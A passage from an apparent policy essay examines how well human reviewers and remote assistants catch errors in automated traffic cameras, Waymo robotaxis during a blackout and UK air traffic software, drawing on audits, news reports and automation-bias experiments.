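The reply also brings the defenders closer to Green, whose proposal relies on the same kind of institutional checking. Gaube and colleagues admit that oversight fails easily, may sometimes be beyond human ability, and can create an illusion of control when poorly designed. The remaining disagreement is largely about the burden of proof, as Green would presume that a reviewer is ineffective until the agency shows otherwise. That seems right for high-stakes decisions, because an organisation can test its reviewers far more easily than the public can.

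Green's last objection is that even excellent reviewers may make a system with the wrong purpose look respectable, and better design can't solve that problem. If a traffic signal network counted only vehicles, an operator could catch every malfunction and pedestrians would still be left waiting at the kerb.

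## Do reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Green would make agencies prove that their reviewers can do the job. Traffic cameras are a good place to look for that proof. Software flags possible offences, staff look at the pictures, and someone counts how many cases pass each check. Most cases also have a right answer, such as whether the driver was holding a phone. Queensland and New York run large programmes of this kind, and both say that a person checks every case before anyone has to pay.

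### Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras

Queensland has issued fines since November 2021 from cameras that photograph passing cars. Software on the camera flags pictures that may show a phone in the driver's hand or lap, or a seatbelt worn wrongly. An employee of the camera supplier looks at each flagged picture. Those that still look like offences go to the Queensland Revenue Office, where two people review them and decide whether to issue a fine. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the number of cases at each stage in 2024.

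| Who checks | Cases received | Cases passed on | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 208.4 million | 2.7 million | 98.7% |
| Supplier's staff | 2.7 million | 137,000 | 94.9% |
| Revenue office | 137,000 | 114,000 fines | 16.8% |

About one assessment in 1,800 ended in a fine. The number of assessments can include the same photograph twice, once for phones and once for seatbelts, and the number of fines includes those that the state later withdrew.

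The software makes human review practical. At ten seconds per case, review would take the supplier's staff about 7,500 hours a year, the work of roughly four full-time employees. Reviewing all 208.4 million assessments at that rate would take more than 300 employees.

The supplier's staff rejected about 19 of every 20 cases, so they are not approving everything. The software passes on doubtful pictures, and the Queensland Audit Office describes the large number of reviews as a way to check more of the software's output while its accuracy improves. The 95% rejection rate is therefore not an ordinary error rate for the software.

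After an employee of the supplier had approved every case, the revenue office rejected one in six. Some of those rejections may have had nothing to do with a mistake, but if the state had relied on the supplier's check alone, it could have sent out up to 23,000 more fines in a year. The second review seems worthwhile here.

#### How good are the human checks?

These figures show that reviewers reject many cases, but the auditors did not report how often the reviewers were correct. They listed inadequate human involvement among the programme's ethical risks and described the controls meant to reduce it. They concluded that the transport department had not done the full ethical risk assessment that state policy requires, and that it still had to assess whether its controls, including human review, were complete and effective.

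The department audits the software every week, checking that its results agree with human assessments. This would show if the software had started to flag the wrong things. But the audit treats the human assessments as correct, so it can't reveal a mistake that the software and the reviewers share.

In 2022, privacy consultants recommended a long-run analysis of how accurate the reviewers' decisions were. Their follow-up, the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024), found that quality checks were in place but that nobody had done the analysis.

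In February 2025, Michael Berkman, a member of parliament, asked for the software's rates of false alarms and missed offences, and the share of fines that drivers contested successfully. The transport minister gave none of these figures in his answer to Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025) and referred the matter to the Treasurer. That October the Auditor-General, Rachel Vagg, told a committee that keeping humans in the loop was "an important control", according to Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025). That control had apparently been in use for four years without anyone measuring how well it worked.

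Western Australia's seatbelt cameras give a rough idea of how often reviewers might miss a system's mistakes. The cameras led to 53,890 notices between 8 October 2025 and 17 April 2026. WhichCar reports that 3,381 motorists asked for a review and that the state cancelled 2,043 notices. *Hàng nghìn tài xế bị camera AI phạt oan* (Lam Giang, 2026) reports that staff had looked at the images before sending the notices.

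Officials say they cancelled fewer than 4% of all notices, and take this to mean that most drivers accept they were at fault. Drivers also pay fines because arguing takes time, so the share of notices issued in error could be higher than 4%. It is certainly lower than the 60% success rate among those who complained, because people with a good case are more likely to complain. Some cancellations involved multiple fines, so they may not all reflect a misjudged picture. Re-examining a few hundred randomly chosen notices would narrow the range far more than either percentage does.

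### Faults that the photograph doesn't show

In 2023 Queensland discovered that its system had wrongly doubled drivers' demerit points, which count towards losing a licence, for some repeat seatbelt offences involving a passenger. Bailey (2023), then the transport minister, told parliament that this had affected 1,842 licence holders between 1 November 2021 and 31 August 2023. AAP's *Camera glitch leaves drivers incorrectly suspended* reports that 626 of them had their licences wrongly suspended.

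The minister said the offences and fines were correct and only the points were wrong, according to Information Age's *AI seatbelt camera wrongly fined 1,842 drivers*, although some headlines described these drivers as wrongly fined. Reviewers could therefore have judged every photograph perfectly for 22 months without discovering the fault, because they were deciding whether a passenger was wearing a seatbelt properly, not working out the penalty. Staff found the fault by analysing offences already issued, according to Queensland Government's *Urgent review commissioned into Camera Detected Offence Program* (2023).

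#### New York's bus cameras

New York's mistake also began with the settings. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's buses, uses cameras supplied by the company Hayden AI behind their windscreens to record vehicles blocking bus lanes and stops. The city's transport department then reviews each case and issues the ticket.

In 2024 the programme wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles on the M79 and Bx35 routes. NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations* reports that more than 870 of them were in legal spaces. Nobody had programmed the system to recognise the stretches of 79th Street where the bus lane is interrupted and parking is allowed. The rest were ticketed during a warning period, when even drivers who were blocking the lane should not have had to pay.

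The city said a person reviews every ticket from its automated cameras. It would not say how many reviewers it has or why they missed these errors. Its red-light, speed and bus-lane cameras produce more than 40,000 violations a day. Spending even 30 seconds on each would take over 330 hours, the work of about 42 people on eight-hour shifts without a break.

A lack of time might explain some of the errors, but the warning-period tickets have a simpler explanation. A picture of a car in a bus lane looks the same whether fines start that day or next month. To notice the mistake, a reviewer would have had to know the route's start date and compare it with the date on the case, with nothing in the picture to prompt her.

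The tickets for legally parked cars are harder to judge. If a reviewer saw only a car beside the kerb and a label calling it a bus lane, she would have needed a separate map of the parking rules to know that the label was wrong. But one driver, Johnatan Cuji, said the photograph on his ticket showed him parked before the line where the lane began, and NBC New York agreed that it did. So at least some reviewers had the evidence in front of them and missed it, perhaps because they trusted the software or were in a hurry.

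Adding reviewers helps catch misread pictures, but not map errors if the reviewers all rely on the same map. Suppose a system wrongly flags 20 cars, ten because of blurred pictures and ten because of a mistake in the map. A reviewer who catches 80% of the blurred cases but relies on the map leaves 12 wrong tickets. A second, equally good reviewer would catch most of the remaining blurred cases, but the ten map errors would still get through. In the earlier test of whether review is worthwhile, the reviewer's chance of catching an error is therefore 80% for blurred pictures and zero for map errors, so a single average would be misleading.

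The MTA's 60-day warning period is a better safeguard, but the second fault disabled it. The period exists partly so that staff can find problems before drivers have to pay. Because the tickets went out early, drivers found the problems instead. *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers who block bus lanes* (Rose, 2025) describes a dermatologist, George Han, who received about a dozen tickets for parking legally. He contested them without much success and received apologies only after a local television station told his story. The MTA cancelled all the mistaken tickets and refunded the drivers who had paid.

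Someone could have spotted the pattern without looking at any photographs. If a short stretch of one street suddenly produces hundreds of tickets, and the same car gets ten of them, a map error is a likely cause. Reviewers saw Han's tickets one at a time, and each looked ordinary.

Hayden AI's chief growth officer said the errors "had nothing to do with the AI" and blamed the configuration. That distinction is fair for an engineer repairing the system, but it matters less to a council deciding how much to rely on human review, because the promise was that a person would check the ticket, whatever caused the error.

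#### Alameda and Los Angeles

The Alameda-Contra Costa Transit District (AC Transit), which serves the area around Oakland, California, also has AI cameras on its buses. When the software detects a possible offence, it sends law enforcement staff a 10-second video, a picture of the number plate, and the time and place, and they decide whether to issue a fine. AC Transit's *Automated Camera Bus Stop Enforcement Warnings Start August 7* reports that between 16 June and 25 July 2024 the cameras on one bus corridor produced 1,102 cases, 787 of which had so far led to citations.

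That is 71%, compared with 22 citations from 879 cases in June and July of the previous year, when someone had to switch the camera on by hand. The AI may have supplied much better evidence, or reviewers may have become more willing to approve cases that software had selected. We can't tell which from the totals.

The district extended the cameras to bus stops that autumn, and people began to receive $110 fines for parking legally. According to Alameda Post's *AC Transit AI Cameras Issue Tickets Mistakenly*, at least six parents at one preschool got warnings or fines after parking outside the bus stop area, one of them nearly a block away. The newspaper's writer, Jean Chen, was fined for using a metered space in front of another stop. She admitted that the small, grainy photograph made her car look illegally parked. A payment record proved that she had parked legally, but the reviewer didn't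 have it. AC Transit did not tell the newspaper how many fines were mistaken, so these cases don't show how common the errors were.

Reviewers can also miss what happens after a video ends. On 24 September 2026 another Hayden AI camera recorded a Los Angeles couple's car in a bus lane, and they received a $293 ticket about a week later. They say they had stopped to let pedestrians pass before turning into a garage. FOX 11's *LA couple fights $293 AI bus lane ticket* reports that the city's video ends before the car turns, while the couple's dashboard camera shows the turn seconds later. A traffic officer reviews the evidence in Los Angeles too, but by the couple's account that evidence lacked the decisive few seconds. Their challenge was still undecided in November.

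#### Both programmes today

New York has greatly expanded its use of cameras since the mistaken tickets. By July 2026 they covered 67 bus routes, according to *The MTA bus routes that slowed down* (Quigley, 2026). In 2025 they led to about 404,000 tickets for double parking, more than the police issued. In October the MTA announced that two more Brooklyn routes would be added after a 60-day warning period, BKReader reported.

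A ticket now requires pictures from two buses, taken more than five minutes apart. This should protect a driver who pauses briefly, as the Los Angeles couple say they did, but it would not protect someone in George Han's position if both buses used the same wrong map.

The MTA also publishes data on rejected cases, which researchers can use to count unreadable plates but not how often a reviewer stopped a wrongful ticket. reports.jehiah.cz's *MTA Rejected Bus Camera Violations* lists reasons for rejection such as missing vehicle records, exempt emergency vehicles and technical problems, but none of the reasons is that the car was parked legally.

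Queensland's cameras were still in use in July 2026, when IBTimes UK's *Woman Had Phone Face-Down on Her Lap While Driving* reported a driver's A$1,251 fine. She said the phone was face down on her lap and both her hands were on the wheel, but state law forbids even resting a phone on the lap. Another reviewer would not have helped her, because her own account describes an offence. According to WhichCar, transport minister Brent Mickelberg has defended the programme's safeguards and said his department is acting on the audit's recommendations.

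### What the software leaves out

In both programmes, reviewers see only what the software selects. In Queensland, the software dropped about 205.7 million assessments in 2024. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads says in its privacy assessment that the system deletes the pictures it doesn't flag. This protects the privacy of millions of drivers who did nothing wrong, but it also removes the evidence of any offence the software missed.

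The published totals don't show how many offences the software missed. Suppose all 114,000 fines were correct. The software would have missed about 12,700 offences if it had caught 90% of them, and 114,000 if it had caught half. In both cases the supplier's staff would have received the same pictures and rejected the same ones. The system could therefore issue few wrongful fines and still miss many offences, and the reviewers would have no way to notice.

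Missed offences matter less to an individual driver than a wrongful fine, but they can still make a scheme unfair. If the software missed more offences behind tinted windows, for example, drivers with clear windows would be fined more often for the same behaviour.

An agency could estimate how many offences the software misses by having people check a random sample of the images it drops. If they checked 55,000 of Queensland's 205.7 million assessments, each offence they found would represent about 3,700 over the year. If they found none, the agency could be 95% confident that the software missed fewer than about 11,200 that year. At ten seconds each, the checks would take about 150 hours. The state would have to keep some pictures of innocent people a little longer, so it would need strict rules on who could see them and when to delete them.

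Examining discarded cases can reveal problems, as it did with New York's speed cameras. According to Streetsblog's *Audit* (2024), the city comptroller found that an outside contractor had rejected more than 40% of the pictures in the previous year before a city analyst saw them. Covered and obscured number plates were a large part of the problem.

Each kind of fault in these programmes calls for a different check:

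| Fault | Can the reviewer see it? | A check that could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags an innocent driver | Usually, if the picture is clear | Review of each picture |
| Map omits a legal parking space | Sometimes | An independent map, or ticket counts for each street |
| Fines start too early | Not from the picture | Comparing the first tickets with the official start date |
| System applies the wrong penalty | Not from the picture | Recalculating a sample of penalties |
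| Software overlooks an offence | No | A random sample of what it dropped |

### What happens when researchers plant the errors

Nobody knows for certain how many errors reviewers miss in the field, but researchers can run experiments on cases with known answers and count exactly how many cases people get wrong. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

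The researchers measured the differences in Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

Two of the experiments show that adding people can lower or raise an AI's accuracy. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%. Together they managed 69%, because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%.

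The same pattern held across the whole collection. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI's advice is bad. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence level made no reliable difference on average.

Judging Queensland's photographs is probably more like identifying birds than spotting fake reviews. The supplier has set the software to flag doubtful cases, and people can see things in a picture that misled it. If the state fined everyone the software flagged, it would issue around 2.7 million fines instead of 114,000. The meta-analysis gives less reason for optimism about a reviewer who questions a traffic forecast, because software may already forecast traffic better than she can.

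It is also a poor guide to rare errors, because the AI in the hotel experiment was wrong more than a quarter of the time, which gives people plenty of reason to stay alert. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for objects in cluttered images, much like baggage screeners. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers of a system that is nearly always right may therefore do worse than the experiments on AI advice suggest.

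#### Newer experiments on automation bias

Training doesn't remove the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions. That group scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the doctors given sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

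The trial was small and had errors in half its cases, far more than a working system should make. But these doctors were free to ignore the suggestions, had the facts of each case in front of them and knew that AI makes mistakes. A reviewer of parking tickets has less training and much less time.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested 1,372 people on reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In their first experiment, some people could ask an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. Compared with people who had no assistant, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Wrong advice still lowered accuracy in later experiments, where the researchers paid people for correct answers and gave them immediate feedback. Reviewing photographs is a different task from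 solving puzzles, but the result suggests that reviewers would still miss some mistakes even if they had a stronger reason to catch them.

The design of the job also affects how many mistakes reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more of the wrong ones. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and this attitude predicted performance better than age or education did. A camera office could apply the first finding by making it as quick to reject a picture as to approve it. The second is harder to use, since sceptical reviewers might reject too many good cases.

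#### When review works

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two screening systems. In the usual one, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that the system with software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system, with 44% less reading work.

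The trial could also count the cancers that screening missed, because some women develop symptoms and are diagnosed between screenings. Gommers and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that the new system was no worse. When a camera overlooks a driver on the phone, no later event reveals the mistake unless the driver crashes.

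The Swedish arrangement differs from the traffic cameras in ways that help to explain its success. At least one person read every scan, and the software determined only how many people did. The readers were specialists who could examine the whole scan, and a patient's later diagnosis provided an answer independent of both the software and the reader.

Few transport agencies could copy all of this, but they could copy some of it. A reviewer is most useful when she can judge the case at least as well as the software, has information that doesn't depend on the software's settings, and can reject its answer without extra work. In New York, reviewers would have needed an independent parking map and each route's start date on their screens. In Alameda, they might have needed a sharper photograph and the parking meter's records.

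Agencies could test how well reviewers catch mistakes. Queensland's revenue office, for example, could give its staff 500 photographs of drivers known to be innocent, in a separate exercise. If staff wrongly approved 25 of them, the estimated error rate would be about 5%, give or take two percentage points. The office could choose the photographs from the tens of thousands of rejected cases it already has, though someone independent would have to confirm that the rejections were right.

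## Can a person answer in time?

Staff who check camera fines can take as long as they like over a photograph because the car has already gone. Someone helping a moving vehicle has to answer before the situation changes, and may get hundreds of requests at once, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of the city and darkened its traffic lights. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers without power. Just over 800 of Waymo's driverless taxis entered the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

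When a Waymo car's software meets an ambiguous situation, it can ask a remote assistant, an employee who gives information or advice but does not drive the car. The software may accept or reject the answer. Waymo had programmed the cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but the software sometimes also asked a person for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. They also sent "a concentrated spike" of requests, which created a backlog, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer.

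Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some cars stopped more than once. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his flat and his Uber driver had to swerve through them.

At least three of the cars hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, compared this with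 the 30 seconds he said the law requires.

Waymo paused its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. At a hearing in March 2026, its staff said it had not stopped sooner because the electricity company's repair estimates had been too optimistic and because Waymo's protocol was to let riders finish their trips. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, said of its communication with the city, "Absolutely we did not perform well."

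Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once. He said it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started, and worried that thousands of stopped robotaxis might block the roads after an earthquake. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules to guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure. Both thought companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

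### Why the queue grew so fast

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43, according to its February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey. The company says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, so that is probably enough assistants on most days.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly an adequate staff can become too small. Suppose 800 cars share 30 assistants, and each request takes two minutes to answer, so the assistants can handle 15 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends a request every 80 minutes, for a total of 10 a minute. If the requests arrive evenly, no car waits. Even if they arrive at random, the chance of any wait is about one in 40, according to a standard queueing formula.

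When the lights go out, each car sends a request every 20 minutes, so 40 requests arrive each minute and the backlog grows by 25 a minute.

| Minutes since the lights went out | Requests waiting | Wait for a car that joins the queue now |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | 8 minutes |
| 10 | 250 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 500 | 33 minutes |

If the power returned after 20 minutes and requests fell back to 10 a minute, the assistants could handle only five more a minute, so clearing the backlog would take another 100 minutes. Even with 60 assistants, the backlog would grow by 10 requests a minute during the outage. To prevent a queue, the company would need 80, and about 60 of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. But if better software removed three-quarters of the requests, the original 30 could cope.

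The example simplifies by keeping the rate of requests constant. A stalled car may stop sending requests, but it may also block other cars, which then send their own. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that companies may also handle their queues badly, which could cause spiralling delays. If five robotaxis are stuck nose to tail at a junction, answering the last one first frees none of them. Waymo told the city it has since created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

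Judging by Waymo's own figures, the timing of the requests seems to have caused more trouble than their number. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a two-minute answer, and the requests had been spread evenly over the eleven hours from noon, Waymo would have received about 11 a minute, enough work for 21 assistants. The comparison is rough, because Waymo's staff also serve other cities and the company has not published the number of requests or how long each took.

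Waymo's letter says it plans staffing from records of requests by city and time of day and from projected trips and mileage. Most of these requests come from unrelated problems, such as a delivery van blocking one street and a burst pipe in another. In a blackout, hundreds of cars meet the same problem within an hour and their requests arrive together, so an average over ordinary days is a poor guide to the staff needed on the worst day.

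The same event can also cut cars off from remote help. The San Francisco power cut knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A car without a connection gets no answer, however many assistants are on duty. Waymo also blamed the surge in requests for slow replies on its emergency hotline, so firefighters' calls were competing for staff with requests from the cars that blocked them.

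Similar surges can occur in computer networks, as in the American ground stop of 13 November 2026. WPXI's *Routers' 'incompatibility' was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) reports that L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the FAA's network, blamed two incompatible types of router. The mismatch flooded the network with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which disrupted radio links and radar feeds at 17 of the country's 22 air traffic control centres.

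### Under a second, minutes and hours

How much a person can contribute depends on how long the decision can wait. If a cyclist swerves in front of a car, the software may have less than a second to brake. Waymo's median one-way signal delay is about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from the Philippines, where about half its assistants work. A signal to the Philippines and back therefore takes about half a second, during which a car at 30 miles an hour travels nearly seven metres. The time the assistant needs to think adds to that delay.

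Waymo doesn't use its remote assistants to avoid collisions. People can influence decisions this fast only beforehand, by setting the car's limits and testing it, or afterwards, by studying a crash. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The report found no research or federal standard on how much delay is safe for giving advice, which is less demanding than driving.

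Several seconds or a few minutes is enough for a person to answer a narrow question, such as whether a lane is closed. A broader question takes longer because the person first has to understand the situation. The plant operators Bainbridge described allowed 15 to 30 minutes for this. Waymo's assistants don't watch any particular car between requests, so they start each request knowing nothing about the street. They can reply in seconds only if the software sends a question they can answer after a brief look.

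Even a quick answer to a narrow question can be wrong. A federal investigation described in Senator Markey's report found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car acted on that information even though all the companies that answered Markey said their software would ignore dangerous advice.

A slow answer does much less harm when the vehicle can wait safely. Aurora, which operates driverless lorries, says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) that if nobody answers, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. In San Francisco, by contrast, some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of junctions. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not should arguably lose its "level 4" classification, the engineering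 label for a vehicle that can reach a safe state without a person's help.

When people have hours to respond, they can work out what has happened, ration the remaining capacity and do some of the computer's work themselves. Two failures in British air traffic control give some of the best evidence of how much of that work they can do.

### Entering flight plans by hand in 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, one flight plan caused the software that prepares flight plans for British air traffic controllers to shut down. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, traces the shutdown to a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software was looking for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original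 plan, then tried Deauville in France, whose code is DVL.

The original plan did contain DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace long before entering it, and shut down to keep bad data from reaching controllers. The backup system ran the same software on the same plan and shut down too. All this took about 20 seconds. The software followed fixed rules, so this was not an AI failure. Its manufacturer had accidentally left out a rule that NATS, the air traffic control company, had asked for.

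The software normally handled about 800 flight plans an hour at busy times. Staff at the Swanwick control centre could enter about 60 an hour by hand on seven terminals, or roughly one plan every seven minutes per terminal. NATS had installed the terminals to correct the few plans that the software rejected, and it had not trained staff at its other centre, in Prestwick, to enter full plans.

NATS had some time to respond because its main flight data system always holds the next four hours of flight plans. But those plans became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, height or route. Staff therefore used the terminals mainly to update flights already in the air, and NATS cut new flights to a number they could keep up with. From 11:00 it allowed 360 flights an hour. According to NATS' investigation report, the limit fell to 60 at 12:30 and to 30 at 13:00. Automatic processing resumed at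 14:27, and NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

NATS faced the same kind of queue as Waymo, but it reduced traffic to match its staff. With 800 plans arriving and 60 going out each hour, the backlog would have grown by 740 an hour if NATS had let traffic continue. The review found no safety incidents as a direct result of the failure. Waymo let trips continue in the dark area into the evening. NATS could control demand more easily because it could hold aircraft on the ground, while Waymo's cars were already in the streets with passengers inside.

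Safety was maintained, but the failure affected more than 700,000 people, and the review estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

#### Would more staff have helped?

The review panel asked NATS whether it could expand its capacity to work by hand. NATS estimated that reaching 80% of the software's capacity would take about 200 more people, working around the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. It also expected that much typing to cause more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk. The panel agreed that the expansion was not justified.

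The danger of errors is a better reason than cost to refuse the extra staff, especially since they would spend years waiting to do a job they rarely practised. If they prevented the whole loss, they would pay for themselves by averting one such failure every seven to nine years, and this software had been in use for only five. But at 80% of capacity they would prevent only part of the loss, and most of the savings would go to airlines and passengers.

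The on-call engineer was at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart, which did not work. Staff did not contact the manufacturer until more than four hours after the shutdown. The manufacturer's engineers identified a solution within about 30 minutes, partly because NATS' staff had already ruled out several causes. An earlier call might have restored the software before the tightest limits came into force.

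The panel thought that keeping a more specialised engineer on site at all times might cost too much, but that there was a case for doing so in summer. It also recommended that NATS review its contingency arrangements so that as much traffic as possible could continue without restrictions.

### The September 2026 failure

The Civil Aviation Authority closed the recommendation on contingency arrangements in June 2026, saying that NATS had fully met its intent (CAA, 2026). On 8 September, another fault led to restrictions across the UK.

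In its preliminary report, NATS (2026) blames a previously unknown defect in old software and a rare combination of events. A higher-priority message interrupted a request for an aircraft identification code, which then failed to restart properly and corrupted other flight data. This took about a millisecond, according to Eastern Eye's *How did a software glitch lasting milliseconds ground thousands of flights?*, but the scale of the problem took about two and a half hours to become clear.

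The London control centre, which handles high-altitude flights over England and Wales, lost some of its live flight data. Controllers could still see aircraft on radar and talk to pilots, but they had to coordinate handovers to neighbouring centres by hand instead of automatically. Each aircraft took more of their time, so NATS reduced the number they had to handle.

NATS handled 6,094 flights that day, about 76% of the roughly 8,000 it had expected. That total includes hours when the system worked normally, so it doesn't show how much traffic controllers could manage by hand. The £33m figure in Infosecurity Magazine's *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m* is an estimate by the Cyber Monitoring Centre, which also estimated that 450,000 passengers were affected. Engineers restored the data system within three and a half hours, but airlines needed more than two days to clear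 the passenger backlog.

The preliminary report attributes the failure to a defect in legacy software and mentions no AI, although two days after the failure the South African newspaper *The Citizen* ran an editorial headlined "UK air traffic chaos raises alarm bells about rogue AI threat" (2026). NATS also says the fault was unrelated to the one in 2023, so the June decision to close the recommendation may have been reasonable for the earlier problem. But closing it did not mean that controllers could handle normal traffic without their usual data.

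The government has ordered an independent review by the Civil Aviation Authority. According to CAPA's *UK CAA calls for airline, airport input on Sep-2026 technical incident*, the authority has asked airlines and airports for evidence. Until the authority publishes its findings, the account of what went wrong comes mainly from the company responsible.

### Why both sides claim San Francisco

Supporters of letting a system act alone can point to the 7,000 dark traffic signals that Waymo's cars crossed. On this view, the trouble came from the requests for human confirmation, which Waymo had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The company responded by relying less on people. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the hearing that it can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

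Supporters of human involvement can point to the cars that stopped in the road until somebody came to move them. A driver in the seat could have moved them without waiting in a queue. Tesla's robotaxis in the city had human drivers on board, and Elon Musk said the power cut did not affect them. Joseph Augusto, a rideshare driver who was stuck in heavy rain behind a stalled Waymo, told state regulators that "there was no driver, no quick response", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

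By the earlier test of when review is worthwhile, whether Waymo was right to drop the confirmations depends largely on how often an assistant told a car not to go. If the assistants approved nearly every crossing, the checks caused a traffic jam for little benefit. But if they regularly stopped cars from pulling out in front of a fire engine, dropping the checks replaces the traffic jam with a danger that is harder to see.

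Waymo has not published that figure. In January it refused to tell the regulators how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, but it later supplied the number. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to say how often their remote staff help the vehicles.

On the available evidence, Waymo's change makes sense for dark signals. The cars already had a rule for them, there were many questions, and slow answers were blocking streets. But Koopman's criticism was about when to suspend the service. That decision came up once, covered hundreds of cars, and could have taken a manager a few minutes. It also makes sense for a person to check outage notices sent to the whole fleet, since a mistake would affect every car.

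A company could also limit the damage while the manager decides. Software could stop sending cars into an area once 100 requests were waiting, a backlog that would take four minutes to build up in the invented example. As with the smoke-filled tunnel, a person would then decide when to send cars in again. Cars already in the area would still need somewhere safe to stop.

There were still few rules on remote assistance in early 2026. Markey's investigation found no federal standards for it, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he called for some. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles said after the outage that it was writing rules on how responsive remote drivers must be. State law also requires companies to keep their cars out of an area when emergency services tell them to.

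A limit on response times would be easy to meet on an ordinary day, so regulators would also need to test companies during a surge in requests. In the hypothetical queue, the wait passes 30 seconds within about a minute of the lights going out. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who has written with Smith on planning for such emergencies, wants regulators to require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated disasters. In one simulation, traffic signals could fail across a third of a city while the mobile network is down.

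## How errors spread through supply chains, and whether preset limits can replace a reviewer

A stock order can usually wait longer for an answer than a robotaxi at a dark junction, but a large retailer places too many orders for people to check each one. Retailers usually rely on preset limits instead, such as a maximum order size. Whether a limit is enough depends partly on how far a mistake spreads. A bad signal phase mostly delays the cars at one junction, but when a shop orders too much, its supplier may mistake the order for customer demand and order more from its own supplier.

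### The Beer Game

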